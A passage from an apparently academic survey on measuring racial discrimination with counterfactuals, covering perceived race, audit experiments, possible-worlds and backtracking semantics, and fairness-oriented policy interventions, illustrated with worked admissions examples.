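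Weinberger's account requires the signal to track race accurately. It therefore implies that if an employer rejects a white applicant because he mistakes her for Black, she has not suffered racial discrimination, which seems wrong. Weinberger accepts that this may be controversial and regards such cases as marginal. Greiner and Rubin's account handles them better, since the employer treated her worse because of the race he perceived.

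Signal manipulation also misses discrimination in which nobody detects an individual's race. Weinberger's example is redlining, in which lenders treat areas with many minority residents differently. The method also works poorly when almost everything about a person carries a signal. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which a man spoke Hillary Clinton's words and a woman spoke Donald Trump's, copying the candidates' gestures. Many spectators reacted more negatively to the male Clinton than they had to Clinton herself. This doesn't settle whether sexism hurt Clinton, because some of them disliked how much he smiled, and people may judge a smiling man and a smiling woman differently. A fairer test might have changed the smiling too, but it is hard to say what else it should have changed. Weinberger concludes that causal tests are most useful for narrow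 questions, such as how an employer responds to a résumé, and may have no clear meaning when the relevant signals can't be listed.

### Perceiving other things through race

Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann think the problem also affects narrow questions. In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, they say they believe race is a social category made up partly of inequalities. If so, a decision-maker who perceives someone's race perceives much more than skin color or ancestry, and this affects how she understands everything else in the file.

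They illustrate this with an anthropologist who visits a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a small stick, sometimes with a pointed hat and a warty nose and sometimes without. The movements are the same, but people who take the woman for a witch see her casting a spell, while the others see someone talking to herself and waving a stick. If only the first group screams, we can't divide their fear into a response to the witch and a separate response to the stick.

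Two files that are identical apart from race can lead a prosecutor to different beliefs about the arrestees. Suppose one arrestee is Black, the other is white, and neither has been arrested before. If the prosecutor knows that Black people face a higher risk of arrest, she may find the clean record more surprising in the Black arrestee's file. Similarly, if both were arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighborhood in Brooklyn, she might expect to find the Black arrestee there but not the white one.

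Some experimental evidence supports this. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite research in which people were more likely to interpret a push as violent if they thought the person pushing was Black.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the argument to a study by Johann Gaebler and colleagues, who found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged Black and white arrestees with similar records at similar rates. Gaebler and colleagues took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect on charging, and said their estimate did not cover discrimination at earlier stages, such as arrest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that earlier discrimination can't be set aside, because it helped produce the beliefs prosecutors now associate with race.

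This reply seems right about the prosecutor's beliefs but not about the arrestee's record. Past discrimination can make a prosecutor more suspicious of Black arrestees, and it can give a particular arrestee a longer record. An experiment that changed the race in the file would capture the effect of her suspicion but leave the record unchanged. We can still distinguish discrimination by the prosecutor from discrimination by the police who made the earlier arrests, even if one helps explain the other.

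More importantly, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that two people having the same file doesn't determine what treating them equally requires. Suppose prosecutors charge white arrestees more often than Black arrestees with the same number of prior arrests, because they give less weight to arrests that heavy policing helped produce. Whether this discriminates against white arrestees depends on whether prosecutors ought to make that allowance, and we can't determine that by experiment.

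The finding that names changed employers' decisions still stands, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say they don't dispute the moral conclusions people have drawn from much of this work. Their argument matters more when a study finds no gap. Prosecutors who treat people with the same record alike may still be unfair if the same number of arrests reflects different behavior in the two groups.

### How education changes perceived race

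The rest of a person's file also affects her perceived race. Rose (2022) builds this into an economic model in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*. A decision-maker observes characteristics *X*, such as skin color, clothing, speech and education. A "race function" *r*(*X*) maps them to a number between 0 and 1 representing how far the decision-maker sees the person as Black rather than white. The decision can depend both on *r*(*X*) and directly on *X*.

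This makes discrimination hard to measure, because the same characteristic can matter in both ways. An employer who prefers graduates may value their skills, but he may also see them as more white. In an experiment Rose cites, people were more likely to classify the same face as white when it appeared above a suit and tie than above a janitor's overalls.

When perceived race depends partly on education, the usual method of comparing people with similar qualifications can also mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company pays everyone it perceives as White 100 and everyone else 80. It perceives 80 percent of dark-skinned workers and 20 percent of light-skinned workers as non-White, so their average wages are 84 and 96, a gap of 12. Among graduates, it perceives 60 percent of dark-skinned workers and 20 percent of light-skinned workers as non-White, so the averages are 88 and 96,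 a gap of 8. A researcher who compared only graduates might conclude that education explained a third of the gap, even though the penalty for being perceived as non-White is 20 both among graduates and in the whole workforce.

Rose found signs of this in a US survey that recorded how its participants spoke. Taking account of education and test scores greatly reduced the wage gap between Black and white workers, but it also reduced the difference in how often listeners classified the two groups' speech as Black. Rose calculates that if employers judge race by speech, the true reduction in the wage gap was 40 percent smaller than it appeared.

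The best evidence on employers themselves comes from Brazil, where companies report their workers' race to the government. *Perceptions of Race in the Labor Market* (Sant'Anna, Sardoschau and Schmeißer, 2026) studied 330,000 workers who had also run for political office. As candidates, they had declared their race and supplied a photograph, from which an algorithm measured skin tone. The employer's classification differed from the worker's own in more than 20 percent of cases, and employers often disagreed about the same worker's race.

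Among workers with the same skin tone, university graduates were 10 percentage points more likely to be recorded as White by their employers than those who had not finished high school. The pattern held among people who reported the same race for themselves and worked in the same occupation at the same company. Education was not randomly assigned, so graduates may also have differed in dress or speech, but even then employers would have been judging race partly by signs of status.

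Sant'Anna and colleagues correct for this by dividing the effect of skin tone on wages by its effect on perceived race. In our invented company, this gives 12/0.6 = 20 for all workers and 8/0.4 = 20 for graduates, the correct penalty in both cases. In the Brazilian data, a standard increase in darkness went with 2.6 percent lower wages and an 11-point higher chance of being recorded as non-White, which implies a penalty of about 23.5 percent. Among workers with the same demographic characteristics, company and occupation, the penalty was 8.0 percent. The usual method, which compares the wages of workers recorded as White and non-White, gave 14.8 percent without these controls and 2.1 percent with them.

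We can treat the 8.0 percent as a measure of discrimination only if we assume that skin tone affects wages solely by changing the racial category in which employers place a worker. This assumption would fail if employers preferred lighter skin even among workers they considered non-White, or if skin tone were related to productivity differences that the data do not record. Still, the comparison shows that a small remaining gap is weak evidence that employers treat racial groups alike.

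Researchers can also use changes in perceived race to test for racial bias. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* (Gera and Pierson, 2024) studied 54,170 drivers in Arizona, Colorado and Texas whom police had recorded as white at one traffic stop and Hispanic at another. Officers were 0.4 percentage points more likely to search the same driver when they recorded the driver as Hispanic. The average search rate was 1.7 percent. The difference was similar after accounting for the officer, place and time.

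This comes closer than most studies to Greiner and Rubin's ideal of the same person with a different perceived race. But a driver might wear different clothes or drive a different car on another day, which could affect both the perceived race and the decision to search. The order is also uncertain, because an officer may have recorded a driver as Hispanic after deciding to search. Gera and Pierson consider this less likely, since people judge race very quickly, and point out that it would also be a worrying form of bias.

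### Two effects from one experiment

Leavitt argues that an experiment can measure a causal effect without holding everything else equal. It only has to assign files to decision-makers at random, and the researcher can then choose which files to compare. This argument addresses the concern that no experiment can isolate an effect of race if race affects how people read a file and the file affects how they perceive race.

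Suppose prosecutors charge 70 percent of arrestees with long records and 30 percent of those without, whatever their race. Suppose also that 60 percent of arrestees with *A* = 1 have long records, compared with 30 percent of those with *A* = 0. These numbers are invented.

| Race in the file | Charging rate, long record | Charging rate, short record | Average for the group's own mix of records |
|---|---|---|---|
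| *A* = 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 |
| *A* = 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42 |

The all-else-equal effect, which holds the record equal, is 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 for long records and 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 for short ones. The within-race effect, which uses each group's own mix of records, is 0.54 − 0.42 = 0.12.

One experiment is enough to estimate both effects. A researcher could randomly assign one file to each of 400 prosecutors, with 100 files for each combination of race and record, to estimate the four charging rates in the table. She would then weight the two kinds of record equally for both groups, or by each group's own mix, depending on which effect she wanted.

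Leavitt distinguishes two conditions that researchers often treat as one. The first is that every prosecutor has the same chance of receiving each kind of file. Otherwise, prosecutors in heavily policed areas might receive more files with *A* = 1 and also charge more people in general, which would look like an effect of race. The second is that race is unrelated to the other contents of the files. Researchers usually ensure this too, but Leavitt proves that an unbiased estimate doesn't require it. It matters only if a researcher compares the raw averages, in which case it makes the result an all-else-equal effect.

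Researchers can also hold some features equal and let others vary. In a study of police violence, they might compare civilians who are equally likely to be carrying a weapon, since that could justify force, but let their clothes and neighborhoods differ as they typically do between groups.

In the Spanish-language campaign experiment that Leavitt reanalyzed, Hispanic adults in the United States heard a speech by an invented politician, whom the researchers introduced as either Josh Martin, who is White, or Josué Martínez, who is Latino. Some of the recordings included two sentences in Spanish, with either an American or a native accent. The listeners rated the politician on a scale from 0 to 1:

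| Politician | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Latino | 0.49 | 0.62 |

With the accent held equal, the effect of being Latino was −0.01 (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.03). To estimate the within-race effect, Leavitt used data on real candidates for the US House of Representatives who had advertised in Spanish. Of the Hispanic candidates, 83 percent had a native accent, compared with 4 percent of the others. With the accents weighted by these shares, the effect was 0.10 (interval 0.04 to 0.15).

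Leavitt takes the second result as evidence of a preference for Hispanic candidates, but the table is also consistent with voters who care only about accents. A White politician with a native accent did as well as a Latino one, so the 0.10 doesn't show that listeners responded to the politician's ethnicity apart from the accent.

The prosecutors' within-race effect would likewise still be 0.12 if nobody had told them anyone's race. When cases are randomly assigned to prosecutors and the weights match the real population, this effect equals the difference between the two groups' charging rates, which demographic parity requires to be zero. The within-race effect therefore can't distinguish a prosecutor who considers race from one who considers only records. The all-else-equal effect can, but it doesn't measure how much more often prosecutors charge people with *A* = 1.

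In the campaign experiment, researchers also asked listeners about the politician's perceived ethnicity. Leavitt estimates that perceiving him as Hispanic raised the rating by 0.14 when the speech was entirely in English, but had no detectable effect when the speech included Spanish. Accent also changed perceived ethnicity. When Josh Martin spoke English, 8 percent of listeners perceived him as Hispanic, compared with 35 percent when he spoke Spanish with a native accent.

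### What does an algorithm perceive?

An admissions formula has no beliefs about an applicant, so it is unclear what changing its perception would mean. Leavitt separates studies of the race a decision-maker encounters, such as one stated in a file, from studies of the race the decision-maker perceives. For a formula such as *D* = *S* − 3*A*, we need only the first kind. The closest we can get to changing the office's belief is changing the recorded *A*, which is the same as flipping the attribute.

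Algorithms are easier to study than prosecutors in one respect. A prosecutor who has read one file may be tired or distracted when she reads the next, so researchers have to compare different prosecutors and rely on chance to make them similar. An auditor can run the same program on every possible file. Once she has chosen the mix of files, she can calculate both of Leavitt's effects without an experiment.

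The idea of perception is harder to apply when a program doesn't receive the attribute. Suppose 80 percent of applicants from the north of a city have *A* = 1, compared with 20 percent from the south. One program uses an applicant's address to estimate the probability that she has *A* = 1, then deducts 5 points multiplied by that probability. Another looks up her address in a table and deducts 4 points for the north and 1 point for the south.

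The two programs give every applicant the same score. We could change the first program's estimate of *A*, much as we might change an officer's belief, but the second program has no estimate to change. Discrimination can't require a perception of race, because then only the first program could discriminate, even though an applicant from the north has the same complaint about both.

Language models may have something closer to perceived race, since they can infer someone's ethnic background even from a résumé without a name. An auditor who swaps the name in a prompt manipulates a signal in Weinberger's sense. If the answer changes, she still doesn't know whether the model first classified the candidate by race or responded to the name in some other way. To find out, she would have to identify a representation of race inside the model and show that changing it changes the answer.

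The recorded attribute may be someone else's perception. In the traffic data, it was the officer's judgment, and 9 percent of drivers stopped more than once were recorded under more than one race. The Brazilian records contain the employer's judgment, which varied with the worker's education. If a program used these records to make decisions about workers, an auditor could change the recorded race and keep education the same. This would test how the program responds to the employer's classification, but it would miss any effect education had already had on it.

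## Can counterfactuals be assessed without intervening on the attribute?

Intervention is only one way to give a counterfactual meaning. By the early 1970s, philosophers had a detailed theory of counterfactuals that doesn't mention interventions, and more recent methods leave a person's race as it is and change something else. If one of these approaches works, we could test a decision for fairness without replacing the equation for *A*, the step Holland and many constructivists object to.

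### The most similar worlds

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis evaluate a counterfactual by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. "If Nora had been white, the university would have accepted her" is true if the university accepts her in the worlds where she is white that are most similar to ours.

Similarity is hard to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) discusses Nelson Goodman's example of a match that nobody struck. We believe it would have lit if someone had struck it, because we assume it would still have been dry and surrounded by oxygen. But we can't hold every actual fact fixed, since one of those facts is that the match did not light. Context also matters. W. V. Quine noted that if Caesar had been in command in the Korean War, we could say he would have used the atom bomb or we could say he would have used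 catapults. We might say the first when discussing his brutality and the second when discussing his choice of weapons.

Kasirzadeh and Smart illustrate the problem with an example that Kit Fine published in 1975: "If Nixon had pressed the button, then there would have been a nuclear holocaust." This sounds true, but it would be false if its truth depended on overall resemblance to our world. A world in which Nixon pressed the button and a wire failed would be much more like ours than a world after a nuclear war.

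In 1979 Lewis proposed an order of priorities for judging similarity:

1. Avoid big, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Make the region of space and time that matches ours exactly as large as possible.
3. Avoid small, local violations of the laws.
4. Make the remaining facts approximately similar, which matters little or not at all.

This gives the expected answer about Nixon. The world where pressing the button causes a nuclear holocaust and the world where a wire fails can both match ours until just before he presses it, and both need a small violation of the laws of nature to make him press it. The world where the wire fails needs a second violation, and after that it still matches ours only approximately, because pressing the button would leave a fingerprint and a memory, and removing every such trace would take a widespread violation. The world with the holocaust is therefore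 closer to ours.

Under the same priorities, the change to Nora's race should happen as late as possible. If race is the box she ticks, the change can happen on the day she applies, so her score stays at 66 and the university rejects her. If race depends on ancestry, the change has to happen before her birth, and she might have grown up elsewhere and scored 73. We can use Lewis's theory without mentioning interventions, but we have to decide what race is first.

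### Where the two theories agree

A structural causal model can be seen as a way of measuring similarity between worlds. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) points out that Pearl's method in effect selects the world that requires intervening on the fewest variables. In the admissions model, the closest world with *A* = 0 has the same *U* and the same equations, except the one for *A*.

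In 1998 David Galles and Pearl showed that, for models without loops, the basic rules of structural counterfactuals also hold in Lewis's theory. Structural models with loops also satisfy a rule that Lewis's theory lacks. Joseph Halpern later extended the logic to models whose equations have several solutions or none.

The original structural logic allows only antecedents that set variables to particular values. Briggs (2012), in *Interventionist counterfactuals*, extended it to antecedents containing "or" and "not", and to counterfactuals inside other counterfactuals. Modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer *C* from *B* and "if *B*, then *C*", fails in the extended logic.

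We can see why with our applicant, who has *A* = 1 and a test score of 62. The sentence "If her test score were 62, then if *A* had been 0, her decision score would have been 62" is true in the model. Setting her test score to 62 removes the equation that made it depend on *A*, so setting *A* to 0 then leaves the test score unchanged, and her decision score is 62. Since her test score really is 62, it follows by modus ponens that her decision score would have been 62 if *A* had been 0, but the model gives 72.

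On Lewis's account, supposing something that is already true changes nothing, so this can't happen. A structural model distinguishes a score of 62 that arose in the usual way from a score that someone set to 62. The test in *Carson* requires the score to stay at 62 if *A* changes, and only the second score would.

The theories also differ on "if Nora had not been Latina, the university would have accepted her." For Briggs, this is true only if the university accepts her under every other value of race in the model. For Lewis, only the closest worlds matter, so if she is white in all of those, how the university would have treated her had she been Black is irrelevant. The definition of counterfactual fairness is closer to Briggs's theory because it covers every value the attribute can take.

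### Whose similarity?

Kasirzadeh and Smart object that similarity between possible worlds is vague and that people judge it from different standpoints, so two people can reach opposite verdicts about the same counterfactual. Pearl's answer, as they report it, is that we all experience the same world and share a mental model of its causal structure. They reply that this is a speculative claim about psychology and doesn't settle the ethical question of which worlds we ought to compare.

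Pearl's answer is much less convincing for race than for a gas grill. Nearly everyone agrees on how gas, flame and meat are related, but people who disagree about whether school and neighborhood are effects of race or parts of it don't share a causal model, so they can't settle the dispute by appealing to one.

But the objection has limits too. Even when people's backgrounds lead them to draw different graphs, some of their disagreements will be factual. For example, an experiment could disprove the belief that teachers mark essays the same way whatever name is on them. Standpoint matters most when we choose which facts to hold fixed, and writing down the model at least lets others see what we chose.

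### Keeping the equations and changing the background

In a deterministic model, the equations and background values together determine everything else. If something had been different, either an equation or a background value must have been different. An intervention changes an equation, while a backtracking counterfactual keeps all the equations and changes the background values.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues compare intervening with backtracking using a firing squad. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, two riflemen shoot, and the prisoner dies. Suppose one rifleman had not shot. If we intervene on him, perhaps by jamming his rifle, the other rifleman still kills the prisoner. If we backtrack, we keep the rule that he always shoots when the captain signals. He would then have held his fire only if the court had not ordered the execution, so the other rifleman would not have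 shot either and the prisoner would have lived. In experiments, people tend to backtrack when asked what would have caused the supposed change, but mostly don't when asked about its effects.

Backtracking usually leaves several possible answers, so the method needs a way to weigh them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a backtracking conditional, written P_B(*U*\* | *U*). For someone whose actual background values are *U*, it gives the probability of each set of counterfactual values *U*\*. The calculation has three steps:

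1. **Cross-world abduction:** consider pairs of actual and counterfactual background values, and keep only those that produce both the known facts and the supposed one.
2. **Marginalization:** add up the probabilities over the actual values, which leaves a probability for each set of counterfactual values.
3. **Prediction:** put the counterfactual values into the unchanged equations.

Suppose we ask what would have been different if our applicant's decision score had been 70 instead of 59. With *A* = 1, her decision score is 47 + *U*, so *U* would have been 23 instead of 12. Suppose her 12 points consist of 8 for study habits and 4 for luck. The extra 11 could have come from either or both. If we use normal distributions centered on her actual values, with the same variance for both, the most probable split is 5.5 points from each. If study habits have three times the variance of luck, the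 most probable split is 8.25 points from study habits and 2.75 from luck. How the points are split matters if study habits also affect her college grades and luck doesn't.

*A* might also have been different. With *A* = 0, a decision score of 70 requires *U* = 10, only 2 points from her actual value. A backtracking conditional that made changes in *A* likely enough would therefore favor the answer that she would have had *A* = 0.

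Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest some reasonable properties for the conditional, such as giving the highest probability to no change, but they leave the choice to the modeler. The problem of similarity therefore remains, now in the form of a probability distribution. This is better in one respect, because other people can inspect the distribution and calculate how much the answer depends on it.

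Calculating the answer can also be difficult in large models. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for models built from neural networks. One test used images of handwritten digits in which thicker strokes are usually brighter. To show what a digit would have looked like had it been brighter, the method also made its strokes thicker. The method requires a known causal graph with no hidden common causes, so it doesn't help someone who doubts the graph.

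### Holding the protected attribute fixed

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, use backtracking to avoid changing race or sex. They keep the protected attribute fixed and ask what else would have been different about a person if she had received another decision. They don't need modularity, because they never replace an equation.

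One approach first divides the background variables into those a person could change and those she could not. It then defines an opportunity set, the changeable features that represent her opportunity to get a good result. A predictor gives her equal opportunity if, for each possible decision, her opportunity set would have the same distribution as the whole population's. The approach also measures effort as the distance between her actual features and those she would have had with a different decision.

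In the simplest example, a firm hires everyone from the majority group but only qualified people from the minority. A majority applicant can get the job with or without qualifications, while a minority applicant can get it only with them. Describing this unfairness doesn't require asking what would have happened if an applicant had belonged to the other group.

We can make the same kind of comparison in the admissions model, assuming that *U* averages 0 in both groups and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10:

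| | *A* = 1 | *A* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| *U* needed for a decision score of 70 | 23 | 10 |
| Share of the group with at least that *U* | 1% | 16% |
| Extra *U* needed by someone with *U* = 12 | 11 | None |
| Extra *U* needed by someone with a decision score of 59 | 11 | 11 |

The first three rows show a large disadvantage for people with *A* = 1, but the last row shows none. Someone with *A* = 0 and a decision score of 59 has *U* = −1, so she also needs 11 more points. Measures of effort therefore depend on whether we compare people with the same *U* or people whom the office rates equally. Bynum and colleagues acknowledge that any individual comparison of effort needs a fair baseline, but their definition does not specify one.

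Their criterion for equal opportunity can also be impossible to satisfy by changing the predictor. In a simulated hiring problem, they let circumstances related to age affect one of the applicants' qualifications, and counted that qualification as part of opportunity. No predictor met the criterion, and even random selection would have failed. A lottery would fail in our example for the same reason. People with *A* = 1 would have an average test score of 50 and those with *A* = 0 an average of 60, among both those admitted and those rejected.

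Bynum and colleagues found the same pattern in the law school survey. When they included the entrance exam score in the opportunity set, none of four predictors met the criterion, including a random one and one designed to be counterfactually fair. They conclude that fairness would then require changing whatever caused the imbalance. This result is useful to a government or a school, but an admissions office can't use it to determine which of two imperfect rules treats applicants better.

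### What backtracking cannot show about causes

A backtracking comparison can show that, according to the equations, people with *A* = 1 need a higher *U* to get the same decision, but not that *A* is the reason. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two models have the same backtracking counterfactuals whenever they produce the same observed values from every set of background values, even if their causal graphs differ.

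Suppose that everyone from one region has *A* = 1 and everyone from elsewhere has *A* = 0. In the first model, *A* lowers the test score by 10 points and the office deducts 3 points for *A*. In the second, growing up in the region lowers the score by 10 points and the office deducts 3 points for the region, so *A* has no effect. Both models give every applicant the same scores, and in both, an applicant with *A* = 1 needs *U* = 23 to reach 70. But if we intervene to set our applicant's *A* to 0, her decision score rises from 59 to 72 in the first model and stays at 59 in the second.

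This is why philosophers who use counterfactuals to define causation usually exclude backtracking ones. *A Theory of Structural Determination* treats not backtracking as a minimum requirement for a causal counterfactual. The limitation also has an advantage, since an auditor who backtracks has to know how background values lead to records, but not which recorded variables cause which others.

She still has to know what *U* measures. If it measures how much tutoring helps in one group and how well students get along with teachers in the other, 23 and 10 are amounts of different things, and 23 may not be harder to reach. Bynum and colleagues avoid the question of what it means to change someone's race, but still need an assumption about how to compare people across groups. Their approach also doesn't show whether a woman lost her place because of her race, only what else could have won it for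 her.

### Changing policies and resources

Although a government can't change a student's race, it can pay for a teacher. In *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018), Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, who proposed the original definition of counterfactual fairness, turn from making fair predictions to choosing policies that reduce unfairness.

In one example from Kusner and colleagues, a housing subsidy raises income over ten years by $100,000 for a minority applicant and by $150,000 for a majority applicant, and the difference is due to discrimination. If there is money for only one subsidy, giving it to the majority applicant produces the highest total income. To prevent this, they limit how much anyone may benefit from belonging to her group. If the limit is $40,000, the majority applicant's extra $50,000 exceeds it, so the subsidy goes to the minority applicant.

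They applied the method to 345 New York City high schools, imagining that the US Department of Education would pay for calculus teachers at 25 of them. The aim was to raise the share of students taking college entrance exams. They assumed students could take classes at nearby schools, so a teacher at one school could help students at another. Without a limit on group advantage, all 25 teachers went to mostly white schools. With a strict limit, they went to mostly Black and mostly Hispanic schools.

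We can estimate what a calculus teacher would achieve without supposing that anyone's race is different, but the limit on group advantage requires a counterfactual about race. It compares a school's expected result with the result it would have had if most of its students had been of another race. This counterfactual may be easier to understand for a school than for a person, because a district could change a school's racial makeup by redrawing attendance boundaries. But the school would then have different students, and we would have to say how else they differed from the current ones.

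The Department could avoid the problem by limiting the actual gap in exam-taking between groups of schools. Its standard would then resemble demographic parity, with the same weakness that it can't distinguish between the possible reasons for a gap.

### Removing the injustice behind the evidence

*Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) considers counterfactuals that change the social conditions that make evidence informative. It compares two systems for deciding where to send police. One predicts crime from historical records, and the other uses cameras spread evenly across a city to find crimes in progress. If segregation and lack of investment have concentrated crime in minority neighborhoods, both systems will send more patrols there. Race affects both outputs, so both violate counterfactual fairness, yet the predictive system seems more objectionable.

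Their explanation is that the cameras would still work in a just society, but much of the historical data would stop being useful. To apply their test, we work out why a piece of evidence is informative and whether the reason involves an injustice. If it does, we ask whether the evidence would still be informative in a nearby world without that injustice. Crime records from a busy train station would pass, because crowds attract pickpockets in a just society too.

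Failing the test is a reason to be cautious about using the evidence to punish or restrict people, but it can be a reason to use the evidence to help them. For example, unstable housing may predict treatment failure because patients miss appointments. Loi and colleagues argue that a hospital should respond by offering transport or housing support instead of refusing treatment.

They anticipate the objection that unjust policies have affected so much of society that we can't remove them and leave the rest unchanged. They answer that many mechanisms, such as the optics of a camera, don't depend on injustice, and that we need only reasonable confidence about the others. This seems right for cameras. It also helps that redlining was a particular set of lending practices, so "if redlining had not happened" is clearer than "if Nora had been white".

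In harder cases, it is again unclear which worlds count as similar to ours. Loi and colleagues expect that a person's ZIP code would probably not predict her creditworthiness in a world without residential segregation or racial stratification. But people with similar incomes might still live near each other, in which case ZIP code would predict it. The answer depends on whether the imagined world also has less income inequality, which the instruction to consider a nearby world doesn't specify.

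The fairness test also addresses a different complaint from our applicant's. In a world with equal schools, her test score would still be evidence of what she had learned, so an office that ranked people by test score would pass. But her score of 62 includes a 10-point disadvantage, which counterfactual fairness would require the office to remove.

### Modeling social conditions directly

In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the conditions themselves. They define a social determinant as a feature of a shared setting, such as a neighborhood or school, that social forces have substantially shaped. If the feature is an average over a group of people, the group must not be defined by its members' characteristics. School funding per pupil qualifies. A ZIP code is only a label,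 so it doesn't qualify, although a government can improve the schools within it.

These conditions vary greatly among people with the same protected attributes. In California, the median income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. In a US health system, white women's average age at first breast cancer screening differed by more than three years between richer and poorer areas. An audit that compared people only by race and sex would miss both differences.

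Tang and colleagues argue that an arrow from race to education may stand for the effect of neighborhoods and schools, but the usual calculation changes race, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone changed the schools. They are replying to the possible objection that causal models already include such conditions as steps on the path from race to an outcome.

In the version of the admissions model that includes preparation, *A* lowers our applicant's preparation by 6 points. Suppose that unequal school funding explains all 6. If her school had received equal funding, her test score would have been 68 and her decision score 65, which is the cutoff, so she would have been admitted. This counterfactual is still about an individual and still requires the right equations, but we don't have to suppose that her race was different. We know roughly what more funding would involve, and a city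 could test its average effect in an experiment.

Tang and colleagues also use a simplified model of college admissions to show why such conditions matter when a college tries to correct an injustice. In this model, minority applicants live disproportionately in a poor region, where students are less prepared, and the college reserves places for minority applicants. Non-minority applicants from the poor region may then need higher scores than minority applicants from the rich region. Tang and colleagues prove that this harm is harder to avoid in their model when the regions are more equal, and when the college reserves more places.

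Tang and colleagues' approach has its own difficulties. A neighborhood affects its residents' incomes, and those incomes affect the neighborhood, so models without loops can't represent the whole process. Better schools may also attract different families, which would change the group whose disadvantage we wanted to measure. Tang and colleagues also count the racial composition of a ZIP code area as a social determinant. Supposing a different composition raises some of the same questions about what race is, although the composition can change as people move in and out.

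Measuring conditions such as school funding also can't replace a test for discrimination by the office. With equal school funding, our applicant would have a test score of 68 and a decision score of 65, while a classmate with *A* = 0 and the same test score would have a decision score of 68. An auditor has to change the *A* that the office sees to detect this 3-point difference.
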